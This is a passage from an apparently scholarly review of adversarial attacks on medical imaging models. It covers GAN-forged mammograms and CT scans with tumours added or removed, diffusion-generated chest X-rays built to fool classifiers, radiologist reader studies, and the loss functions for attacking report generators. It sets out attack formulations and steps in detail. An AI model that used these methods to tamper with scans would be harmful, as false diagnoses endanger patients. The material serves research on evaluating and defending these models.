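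These studies also give attackers unrealistic advantages. The attackers usually know the model's weights, and they edit the image after the software has cropped and shrunk it to 224 by 224 pixels. A person with access to a hospital's files would have to edit the full-size image, and shrinking it might destroy the change. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) considers pixel attacks more feasible, and therefore more likely, than edits that add or remove signs of disease. Pixel changes may be easier to compute, but both kinds of attack require access to the image. The doctor whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed said that radiologists look at several views of a patient and read the medical record, so one altered image may change very little.

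Lastly, the studies treat all errors as equal, when they should report separate figures for diseased images changed to normal and normal images changed to diseased. The same doctor said that only the first kind really matters, because a false alarm leads to more tests and somebody will correct it. This goes a little too far, since those tests can include a biopsy, and a person who wants to bill for unnecessary procedures needs false alarms. The distinction doesn't matter much when a white-box attack brings accuracy down to zero, because the model misclassifies both kinds of image, but it matters a great deal for weaker attacks. If a one-pixel attack succeeded on 64% of healthy chest X-rays and on none of those with pneumonia, a study that reported only the average over the two groups would make it appear to work about a third of the time.

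## Scans altered by conditional GANs and shown to radiologists

When an attacker changes each pixel by a grey level or two, a doctor can still read the scan correctly and overrule the model. This safeguard is lost if the attacker adds or removes a tumour, because the doctor's reading is then based on the same false evidence as the model's output. Between 2018 and 2021, three research groups used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make such forgeries and showed them to radiologists.

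### How a GAN learns to make images

In a GAN, the network that makes the images is the generator G, which starts from a list of random numbers z. The network that judges them is the discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on a single formula:

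min over G, max over D: V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real image. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Suppose D gives real images a probability of 0.9 and fakes 0.2. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If G improves until D gives the fakes 0.6, V falls to about −1.02. Once the fakes have the same distribution as the real images, D's best answer is always 0.5, and V reaches its lowest value for a well-trained discriminator, −log 4, or about −1.39.

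In practice, the two networks take turns:

1. Make a batch of fakes with G and collect a batch of real images.
2. Adjust D's weights to raise V on both batches.
3. Make new fakes and adjust G's weights to lower V. The gradient runs back through D to the pixels of the fake, and from there into G.
4. Repeat until the fakes are good enough, then discard D.

Early in training, the discriminator D gives the generator's crude fakes such a low probability of being real that the objective V hardly responds to small changes in the generator G. The usual remedy is to train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same goal but a steeper gradient. Another common failure is for G to turn many different values of the random input z into the same image. A GAN with this problem that was used to add tumours to scans would give every patient the same tumour.

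### Steering the image with a condition

An ordinary GAN produces a random image that resembles its training data, which is of little use to somebody who wants to alter one patient's scan. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added an extra input, the condition c, to both networks:

min over G, max over D: V = average of log D(x | c) + average of log(1 − D(G(z | c)))

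The discriminator D also needs the condition c, so that it can reject realistic images that don't match c as well as unrealistic ones. Otherwise, the generator G could score well with any realistic image.

In their image experiment, Mirza and Osindero used a class label as the condition, so that the label "7" produced a handwritten 7. They also suggested using data of another type, or part of an image, with the network filling in the rest (in-painting). In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), Isola, Zhu and colleagues used a whole image as the condition. Their system, pix2pix, learns from matched pairs, such as a map and an aerial photo of the same streets.

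Matched pairs are a problem in medicine, because no hospital has two scans of the same patient on the same day, one with a tumour and one without. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed the need for them with CycleGAN. It has one generator, G, for turning images of type a (say, healthy) into type b (cancerous), and another, F, for the way back. Each type has its own discriminator, and the full loss is

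L = L_GAN(G, D_b) + L_GAN(F, D_a) + λ · L_cyc

L_cyc = average of ‖F(G(a)) − a‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(b)) − b‖₁

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute pixel differences. L_cyc is low when an image that goes through both generators comes back unchanged. Without this term, G could turn an image of a healthy breast into a convincing image of a different patient's cancerous breast. CycleGAN isn't conditional in Mirza and Osindero's sense, since its discriminators receive only the output, not the source image. It is conditional in the looser sense that its output depends on a chosen input.

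The condition can also be text. *XRayGAN* (2020) generates frontal and lateral chest X-rays from a radiology report, with one module to encode the report, another to build up the image at increasing resolutions and a third to keep the two views consistent. It is meant to give medical students more images to practise on, not to serve as an attack. However, it does the reverse of a report generator, so someone who edited the report first would get an X-ray to match the edited version.

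### Rewarding the generator for fooling a model

None of these losses mentions a model to be fooled. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added one. In their system, AdvGAN, the generator takes an image x and produces a change G(x), and the attacker submits x + G(x) to the target model. Training lowers

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

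L_adv is the target model's loss for the wrong label the attacker has chosen, so it is low when the model gives that label. L_GAN is the standard GAN loss, which uses a discriminator to keep the result realistic. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − b), which is zero unless the L2 norm of the change, G(x), exceeds a limit b. The weights α and β balance the terms. The lesion-limited attack LatAtk takes a similar approach with different loss terms.

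AdvGAN's main advantage over PGD is speed, because a trained generator needs only one pass per image and no further access to the target model. The discriminator also strengthened the attack. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded in 98.3% of attacks, compared with 91.1% when Xiao and colleagues removed the discriminator's loss term, L_GAN, and kept the same budget.

The black-box attack involves training a local copy of the target model on the target's answers, then attacking the copy. When the copy was trained once, on ordinary images, the attack succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time on small colour photographs. When the copy was repeatedly updated using the target's answers to new adversarial images, the rate rose to about 80%. A hospital that limits how many images an outside user can submit would make the repeated-query version harder.

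Xiao and colleagues also showed fifty online workers pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, for two seconds and asked them to pick the more realistic one. They picked the altered photo 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is not very surprising, because no pixel had changed by more than 0.01. A two-second comparison by online workers is also very different from a radiologist's reading.

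An AdvGAN image can cause a model to produce the diagnosis an attacker wants even though the evidence for the right answer is still visible. A scan forged to add or remove a tumour changes the evidence itself, so a model that interpreted the scan perfectly would still be wrong about the patient. Adversarial training can't recover a removed tumour because the pixels no longer show it.

### Mammograms at two resolutions

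Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained a CycleGAN on 680 mammograms, 318 with a suspicious mass and 362 healthy. They gave the network no outline of the masses. It first changed contrast and brightness, then glandular tissue and skin thickness, and only later added and removed masses. The added masses generally looked more realistic than the removals.

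Three radiologists then read 60 images, half of them altered, at 256 by 256 pixels. They knew that a computer had modified some of the images. They rated the likelihood of cancer from 1 to 5 and said whether each image was real. One reader's AUC for cancer was 0.85 on the originals and 0.63 on the altered images. The other two did about equally well on both, but their AUCs on the originals were only 0.67 and 0.75, so the images may have been too small for them to read properly. Only the reader with the large drop could spot alterations better than chance, with an AUC of 0.66.

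The second experiment used 72 images at 512 by 408 pixels. The radiologists' AUCs for cancer fell from 0.78, 0.77 and 0.84 to 0.69, 0.59 and 0.60. Only one of these drops was significant by itself (p = 0.02). The abstract describes all three as significant, but the p-value of 0.008 comes from combining the readers. This time everyone could identify the altered images (AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97) because they had visible grid-like artefacts.

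Becker and colleagues attribute the better detection to the higher resolution. That is plausible, but by then the readers had also seen the results of the first experiment and knew roughly what artefacts to look for, so the study can't separate the effect of resolution from the effect of this knowledge.

Becker and colleagues calculated the AUCs for cancer by scoring each rating against the image's original label. If the alterations had fully reversed the diagnosis, a reader with an AUC of 0.85 on real images would have fallen to about 0.15 on the altered ones, because they would have rated the original cancers as healthy and the healthy images as cancerous. The lowest overall AUC was 0.59, so the alterations seem to have obscured the diagnosis more often than they reversed it. Becker and colleagues conclude that readers would misdiagnose "a substantial proportion" of small images, but they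 don't give the proportion.

Clinical mammograms have about a hundred times the resolution of these images, and Becker and colleagues judged in 2018 that the threat wasn't yet imminent.

### Lung cancers added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) avoided the resolution problem by forging only a small part of the scan. A CT scan of the lungs can have over 157 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Their system cuts out a cube 32 voxels on each side, about 0.02% of such a scan, and blanks a smaller cube in the middle. A conditional GAN based on pix2pix fills in the blank to fit the surrounding tissue, and the software blends the cube back into the scan.

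In-painting also solves the problem of missing pairs, because each real cube can be paired with a copy whose centre is blanked. The blanked cube is the condition, and the discriminator receives it with either the original or the generator's version. Mirsky and colleagues trained one network on cubes with nodules of 10 to 16 mm, so that it always fills the gap with a large nodule, and another on cubes with benign nodules under 3 mm, so that it fills the gap with harmless tissue. They had only 169 large nodules, so they flipped, shifted and rotated them to get 11,323 training samples. Each network took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. They had also tried CycleGAN, but it couldn't add realistic cancers in three dimensions.

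Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 full scans without knowing about the attack. Of these, 30 had cancers added, 30 had cancers removed, 10 had real cancers and 10 were healthy. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. They then learned about the attack and had to identify real, fake and removed nodules in another 20 scans, five of each kind.

The paper gives two different sets of success rates for the attack:

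| | Added, before warning | Removed, before warning | Added, after warning | Removed, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 99% | 94% | 60% | 87% |
| Results section | 99.2% | 95.8% | 70% | 90% |

Mirsky and colleagues don't explain the difference. Allowing for rounding, the two rows agree if the results section counts a lung cancer screening model as a fourth reader that the forgeries fooled every time. For added cancers after the warning, for example, three readers at 60% and one at 100% average 70%. The introduction's figures are therefore probably for the radiologists alone. Later papers repeat them, including *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) and *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of GANs in cancer imaging.

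The detailed results don't quite fit either row. Counted by patient, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removals (90%, not 94%). The screening model, which had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer, still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose scans had removals, although the text says that the attack fooled it completely. These discrepancies are small and don't change the main finding that radiologists who had no reason to suspect tampering believed nearly all the forgeries. They thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up.

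The figures after the warning are much less certain. Three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, giving 15 readings per kind, so 60% is nine readings and 87% is 13. Even if the readings were independent, the true rate for added cancers could lie between about 36% and 80%. They weren't independent, because all three radiologists read the same five scans. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not change the results, because the three agreed closely. But the three had at most seven years of experience, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a chest specialist with 20 years would perform.

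The success rates also don't show how poorly the warned readers detected tampering. They were 61% accurate on added cancers and 39% accurate on removals, raised many false alarms and had low confidence. One of them noticed a pattern that gave away several of the fakes, so a little practice might help, at least until someone retrains the generator.

To check whether they needed a GAN, Mirsky and colleagues also pasted real nodules into healthy scans with a simple automatic method. One radiologist, who was looking for fakes, identified all ten pasted scans as fake, along with three authentic ones. When radiologists were warned about fakes, CT-GAN's added cancers succeeded about 60% of the time, still far better than pasting, which never worked. But the gap is smaller than Mirsky and colleagues imply when they write that CT-GAN "succeeds nearly every time", because that record comes from radiologists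 who weren't looking for fakes.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reach the scans. With the hospital's permission, they got into a radiology department and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner to the archive. The network didn't properly protect images in transit, which the hospital's software supplier said was common. The test covered only one hospital, several years ago, but it suggests that getting access to the files may be easier than expected. The team recommends that the scanner digitally sign each image so that any later change can be detected. The standard file format for medical images already allows this, though they had not seen a hospital archive use it.

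### Real or fake, with no diagnosis

In the largest of the three reader studies, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh. They trained a classifier to detect cancer, then trained one GAN to make healthy images look cancerous and another to do the reverse. The images were 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, with more than ten times as many pixels as those in Becker and colleagues' second experiment.

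The forgeries changed the classifier's answer on 251 of the 363 test images it had got right (69.1%). Removing a cancer fooled the classifier on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), while adding one fooled it on 209 of 319 (65.5%). The classifier had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers without any attack, so it was probably easy to make it miss the others.

To speed up training, Zhou and colleagues started the GAN's discriminator as a copy of the trained classifier, with only the last layer changed, which also gave the attack an advantage. The generator was trained against a network that began with the target's weights, and this may have had an effect similar to AdvGAN's L_adv. They suggest that an attacker could train such a GAN on outside data, but they didn't test this.

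Five breast radiologists then judged whether each image was real, fake or unclear, without making a diagnosis. They read 436 images, half of them fake, then studied 100 examples showing the real image, its fake version and the difference between them side by side. Finally, they read 440 new images. The table shows how often they were right.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after | Real images, before training | Real images, after |
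|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The paper's headline figure, that radiologists spotted 29% to 71% of the fakes, means little without the right-hand columns. After training, Reader 2 caught 65% of the fakes but also called 51% of the real images fake, which is little better than guessing. Reader 5 by then called about a third of the real images fake but only 27% of the fakes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the more experienced readers with little or no downside. But overall accuracy improved only for Reader 3, from 67% to 75%, while it stayed at 82% for Reader 4 and fell for the others. The training was very light, since the readers looked at the examples alone and without explanation, so better teaching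 might help more.

Suspicion alone led readers to reject many real images. In an earlier session, they saw 100 images without being told that all were real. Readers 2 and 4 each accepted only 60 as real, and Reader 5 accepted 53.

These error rates would be a serious problem in a hospital, where almost every scan is authentic. Reader 4, the best of the five, called 5% of real images fake after training. If one mammogram in 10,000 were a forgery, a radiologist with the same accuracy would raise about 500 false alarms and have a 70% chance of catching the forgery. Half of Zhou and colleagues' test images were fake, which makes the burden of false alarms look much smaller than it would be in a hospital and weakens their view that it may be acceptable.

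Because the readers made no diagnosis, the study can't show whether the forgeries would have changed one, or even whether the added cancers looked like cancer to a radiologist. Some of the images may have caused the classifier to err in the way an AdvGAN image does, without containing a lesion that would convince a person. Mirsky and colleagues' blind trial is better evidence of whether forged cancers convince radiologists, though it used fewer images.

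The two mammogram studies also differ on the effect of resolution. Becker and colleagues' readers found fakes easier to spot at the higher resolution, while Zhou and colleagues say that theirs found it harder. Zhou and colleagues base this on two readers who saw both versions. Before training, Reader 1 spotted 61% of the fakes at the lower resolution and 29% at the higher one, but Reader 2 went from 31% to 51%, with many more false alarms. The generator's quality at a given resolution probably matters more than the resolution itself.

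### How far the reader studies apply to a clinic

Only 11 radiologists took part in the three studies, and none of the papers describes giving them the patient's history or earlier scans. This probably makes forgeries look more effective than they would be in practice. The nodules that CT-GAN added averaged 14.4 mm across, and a radiologist who saw nothing at that spot on a scan from a few months earlier might well ask for another scan. Mirsky and colleagues reply that an attacker could simulate a growing nodule across several scans, and that some attacks only need to frighten the patient for a while. Simulating growth would require long-term access to the archive.

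Other features of the studies may make forgeries look less effective than they are. Becker's and Zhou's readers knew or suspected that some images were fake. Zhou's readers all averaged under 20 seconds per image, though the slower ones were no better at spotting fakes. All the generators date from 2021 or earlier, before diffusion models became common, so newer forgeries may lack the artefacts that revealed these fakes.

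### What a forged scan could do to a generated report

The only AI systems the three groups attacked were a lung cancer screening model and a mammogram classifier, so their results don't show how a report generator would respond to a GAN forgery.

In principle, an attacker who forges a scan needs no access to the report-writing model, including its weights and vocabulary, because a model that reads the scan correctly will describe an added tumour or leave out a removed one. Forgery also lets the attacker choose the clinical finding directly, whereas an attack on the text loss may change only the wording.

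Current report generators may be too inaccurate for forged scans to change their reports reliably. R2Gen would probably miss many added findings, just as it misses real ones. A fair experiment would generate reports from the same scan before and after the forgery, and count only the findings that appear in one report and not the other. It would also need scans with comparable real tumours, to measure how often the model mentions them.

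Checking the draft report against the scan would not reveal the tampering either. If someone had removed a tumour from the scan, a report that mentioned no tumour would match it, and the radiologist would have no reason to reject the report.

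## Chest X-rays generated from altered text

CT-GAN needed one network to add tumours and another to remove them. With a text-to-image model, an attacker can describe the change in words instead. Two attacks on chest X-ray classifiers use this kind of model. One edits the patient's report and generates a new X-ray from it, and the other adjusts the text input until the classifier fails.

Both attacks use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise. In training, the developer adds random noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and a description of the original. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the text to guide every prediction. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image (the latent), and a decoder turns the finished latent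 into pixels. Rafferty and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion because it needs less computing power than other generative models. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, by Basudha Pal and colleagues, gives different reasons for preferring diffusion models to GANs: GANs can be unstable to train, produce too little variety and leave artefacts. Neither group tried a GAN on the same task, so the preference rests on general experience with the two methods.

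### Editing the report

CoRPA, the attack by Rafferty and colleagues, alters radiology reports to generate altered X-rays that target image classifiers. The experiment didn't include a report generator.

The images and reports came from MIMIC-CXR. A radiologist with over 15 years of experience picked out phrases that point to one of six labels: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumonia and pneumothorax. The team grouped the phrases into 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" and "consolidation". The attack then has four steps:

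1. Remove negated statements such as "no pneumothorax" from the report, then record each of the 17 concepts as 1 if the remaining text mentions it and 0 if not.
2. Change some of the ones and zeros.
3. Rewrite the report to match, using sentences from other patients' reports for the new concepts.
4. Give the rewritten report to a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, which generates a new X-ray.

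Step 2 has two versions. An inter-class change keeps the disease but changes its signs, to imitate radiologists who describe the same disease differently. For example, a report of pleural effusion might lose its mention of "fluid" and gain a "meniscus sign", the curved upper edge that such fluid often has on an X-ray. An outer-class change keeps the original disease and adds a sign of a second one, such as "infection", to imitate a misdiagnosis.

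Rafferty and colleagues made four altered versions of each of 3,590 test cases, for a total of 14,360 images. CoRPA never queries the classifier it attacks, so they tested seven classifiers on the same images. A classifier failed on an inter-class image if it didn't give the original label. It failed on an outer-class image if its two highest-scoring labels weren't the original disease and the added one. The table shows how often each classifier failed.

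| Classifier | Same disease, different signs | Second disease added | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.5% | 85.5% | 76.1% |
| ResNet101 | 43.3% | 86.0% | 77.5% |
| ResNeXt101 | 55.4% | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 53.6% | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 43.0% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 41.9% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 55.3% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

These failure rates are less alarming when compared with those of a classifier that ignores the image. There are 15 ways to pick two labels out of six, so a classifier that ranked the labels at random would fail on 93% of the outer-class images. The real classifiers failed on 88% on average. Judging by the test set's label counts, 53% of the inter-class images came from patients with pleural effusion, so a classifier that always answered "pleural effusion" would fail on 47% of them. The real classifiers' average failure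 rate on these images was also 47%.

The AUROC figures (the same measure as AUC) suggest the same thing. For the five diseases, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.59 on the generated images, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On real X-rays, the best classifier for pleural effusion scored 0.90. The near-chance results on CoRPA's images could mean that the classifiers are fragile or that the images don't show what the reports describe.

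Rafferty and colleagues also conclude that models with strong resistance to conventional attacks tend to do worse against CoRPA. The three classifiers that CoRPA fooled most often were the three that best resisted SimBA, a black-box attack that changes pixels and checks the model's answer after each change. Two of them, ResNeXt101 and DenseNet161, were also among the three most resistant to FGSM and PGD, but the other model in that group, ResNet101, had the second-lowest failure rate under CoRPA. The seven classifiers' failure rates under CoRPA lie within about six percentage points of each other, so their order doesn't mean much. None of the classifiers had been adversarially trained, so "resistant" here only means that pixel attacks fooled a model less often than they fooled the others.

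### Optimising the text input

In August 2026, Pal and colleagues published an attack that needs no report and starts from the patient's own X-ray. It builds on earlier work that used text-guided diffusion to attack classifiers of breast ultrasound images.

The attacker writes the prompt "chest X-ray image of * pathology", where * is a made-up word with no meaning at the start. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which steers Stable Diffusion. The attack adjusts the text encoder and leaves the weights of the image model and the classifier frozen:

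1. Compress the X-ray into a latent z₀ and mix in random noise n, which gives z = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · n. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original survives.
2. Have the image model predict the noise, using the encoded prompt. Call its prediction n̂.
3. Estimate the clean latent as (z − √(1 − α) · n̂) / √α, and decode it into an X-ray.
4. Run the classifier on that X-ray and calculate the loss for the wrong answer.
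5. Trace the gradient back through the classifier and the image model to the text encoder, and adjust the encoder to lower the loss.
6. Repeat, and keep the successful image with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original.

If the model predicted the noise perfectly, step 3 would return the original latent. An error of size d in the prediction shifts the latent by d × √(1 − α) / √α, which is about a tenth of d when α is 0.99 and three times d when α is 0.1. The noise level therefore partly serves the purpose of ε in a pixel attack, because it governs how far the text can change the image from the original. Pal and colleagues don't report the noise level they used and set no fixed limit on the pixel changes.

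The attack was run on three classifiers in two settings. In the first, the classifier predicted whether one disease, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), was present, and the attack aimed to reverse that prediction. In the second, the classifier scored 15 labels at once, and an attack succeeded if the classifier marked every disease that was present as absent, regardless of its other outputs. The loss in this second setting also penalised visible differences, measured by a separate image network. Unlike CoRPA, this is a white-box attack, because it needs the classifier's gradients.

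These are the AUROCs:

| Task and classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
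| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row. It also kept the images closest to the originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Carlini-Wagner scored 0.85, PGD 0.81 and FGSM 0.52. In one example, the classifier classified an X-ray with an effusion as emphysema, and in another it classified an X-ray labelled "no finding" as showing an enlarged heart.

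But the pixel attacks in this comparison seem to have been unusually weak. PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis by only about 0.01, less than FGSM did, although PGD is normally stronger. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on chest X-rays to 0% by changing each pixel by one grey level. A fully successful attack on the atelectasis classifiers would have pushed the AUROC towards zero, because every healthy patient would score higher than every sick one. Pal and colleagues don't give the pixel budgets or explain why PGD did so little. Their results show that the diffusion attack works on these classifiers but are poor evidence that it is stronger than a well-tuned PGD.

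### Tests of defences against the diffusion attack

Pal and colleagues tried cleaning up the image before classification, using either slight blurring (Gaussian smoothing) or JPEG compression. They also tried adversarial training with two mixtures of clean and adversarial images. They apparently tested these defences only on EfficientNet in the many-disease setting, since the AUROCs without a defence match those for that classifier. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.80.

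| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training, 50% adversarial images | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training, 75% adversarial images | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Pal and colleagues suggest that blurring and compression fail because they remove only fine noise, whereas a diffusion model changes structures and textures. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why blurring and compression also hardly helped against the pixel attacks.

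Adversarial training did better, though an AUROC of 0.54 is still close to guessing. Training with the 75% mixture recovered about 26% of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack, compared with 21% for FGSM, 31% for Carlini-Wagner and 34% for PGD. The diffusion attack was still the most damaging after training, mostly because it had also been the most damaging before.

Pal and colleagues don't report how the retrained classifier performed on clean X-rays, so retraining may have made it less accurate on them. They also don't say whether they optimised the text again for the retrained classifier. If they reused the text optimised for the old one, an attacker who optimised new text against the retrained classifier would probably push the AUROC below 0.54.

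### When the new answer may be right

All of these results depend on which disease the generated image shows. If a generated X-ray shows pneumonia and the classifier predicts pneumonia, the classifier is right, whatever the original label was. Pixel attacks mostly avoid this problem, but a diffusion model can redraw part of a lung, which may change the disease shown.

Rafferty and colleagues deal with this by changing the expected answer. An inter-class image should still show the original disease, and an outer-class image should show both. This works if the generator always draws what the report describes, but they had no radiologist check the images. Suppose the generator receives a report of effusion with "infection" added and draws only the pneumonia. A classifier that ranked pneumonia first and effusion fourth would have read the image correctly but would be counted as fooled.

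The rule is hardest to defend for healthy patients, who supplied more than half of the outer-class images. For them, it required a classifier to rank "healthy" and the added disease as its top two labels. Yet Rafferty and colleagues' own labelling method removes the label "healthy" when a report mentions a disease. The rewriting step also adds a disease without deleting anything, so the image model could receive a report that describes both clear lungs and consolidation, and it isn't obvious what the matching X-ray should look like.

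Pal and colleagues address the objection more directly. They asked a clinician, apparently just one, whether the diagnosis had changed. It stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis setting, which is fairly strong evidence that the attack usually left the disease unchanged. The evidence is weaker in the many-disease setting, where the diagnosis stayed the same for 73.8% of the images. For some of the others, the classifier's new answer may have been correct.

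Pal and colleagues don't say how many images the clinician read, so 95.9% could mean 47 out of 49 or 959 out of 1,000. They also didn't measure how often the clinician would change a diagnosis on seeing the same X-ray twice, so it's unclear how much of the 26% was ordinary inconsistency. In their limitations, they call for more radiologists and a measure of how well those radiologists agree.

Neither group reports a simple control for errors caused by the image model itself. Rafferty and colleagues could have generated X-rays from the unaltered reports and counted the classifiers' errors on those. Pal and colleagues could have compressed, noised and rebuilt each X-ray with an ordinary prompt. If the classifiers did almost as badly on these images, most of the damage would come from the image model and not from the attack. The omission is less serious for Pal and colleagues, who optimised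 against the classifier and kept the image close to the original. CoRPA did neither, so its failure rates could be almost entirely due to the image model.

The objection concerns what these experiments prove about the classifier, and it doesn't make replacing a patient's X-ray any less dangerous. But CoRPA would be poorly suited to replacing one, because it generates the whole image from text, and even the ribs and the outline of the heart might not match the patient's earlier X-rays.

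### Whether radiologists recognise generated X-rays

In a study published in *Radiology*, Tordjman et al. (2026) asked 17 radiologists from six countries to judge 264 X-rays, half of them generated. One set had 154 images of various body parts, half of them made by GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The other had 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built for chest X-rays.

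Before they knew the purpose of the study, the radiologists rated the quality of the first set of images and made diagnoses. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed that some images were AI-generated. Once they knew about the fakes, they sorted real from generated images with an average accuracy of 75% on the first set and 70% on the chest X-rays. More experienced radiologists did no better, according to the publisher's press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), which lists giveaways such as overly smooth bones and lungs that are too symmetrical.

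Chest X-rays made by newer image models are probably harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,280 chest X-rays and mixed them with 320 real ones. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, identified 45% of the generated images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones fake.

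The radiologists caught 56% of the fakes when the model worked from text alone, but only 34% when it also received another person's normal X-ray to modify. Pal and colleagues' attack also starts from a real X-ray, so its images may be harder to spot than CoRPA's, although nobody has compared them. Wang and colleagues later showed each radiologist the modified X-rays that radiologist had missed, each next to a real one. The radiologists picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

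None of these figures measures whether an image fools a diagnostic model. A generated X-ray can look authentic and still get the correct label from a classifier. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists in Tordjman's study were about 92% accurate in diagnosing both real and generated images. The generated images therefore seem to have shown recognisable disease, and a model that named the same disease would have been right about the image. In contrast, the FGSM images in Pal and colleagues' experiment were covered in obvious noise and wouldn't have passed as normal X-rays, but they lowered the AUROC to 0.52 in the many-disease setting.

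Tordjman's team also tested four AI models that can read images, but only asked them whether each X-ray was real. On the images GPT-4o had made, GPT-4o itself was the most accurate, at 85%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least accurate, at 56%. CoRPA could provide X-rays for testing report generators, because each comes with a rewritten report to compare against, but radiologists would first have to confirm that the X-rays match their reports.

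## Attacks tested on models that write medical text

To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to push one score above another. But a report contains dozens of words, and most changes to them would not mislead anyone. The attacker therefore has to decide which words matter before calculating any gradient, and a researcher must do the same before counting an attack as a success.

### What the attacker optimises

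An attacker can reuse the generator's training loss, either raising it for the correct report or lowering it for a false one. Raising it gives no control over which error comes out. To choose the error, the attacker writes a false report y* and looks for the pixel change δ that makes it as likely as possible:

minimise − Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁, x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose the correct report has 60 words, each a single token, including "no pneumothorax", and the false one differs only in saying "small" instead of "no". At that position, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 and "small" 0.02. It gives each of the other 59 words 0.90. The gradient of a word's loss with respect to its own logit is p − 1, where p is the word's probability. If the attacker tries to make the correct report less likely, the gradients for all 60 words have the same size, 0.10, so the attack does not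 focus on "no". If the attacker instead tries to make the false report more likely, the gradient for "small" has a size of 0.98, almost ten times that of any other word. A false report that copies nearly all of the true one is therefore probably an easier target than one written from scratch.

The formula for the false report also assumes, for each word, that the model has already written the false words before it. If the model departs from the attacker's text at the tenth word, the attacker has optimised the next 50 words to follow text that the model did not write.

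Whether an attack produces its target text also depends on the decoding settings. If every word of a 60-word false report has a probability of 0.95, a generator that always picks the most likely word will produce the whole report, but one that samples words according to their probabilities will produce it only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). However, the attacker usually needs only the false finding to appear, not the exact text.

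An attacker can also ignore the words and work on the features that the decoder reads. Write E for the image encoder and x′ for a scan that shows what the attacker wants reported:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

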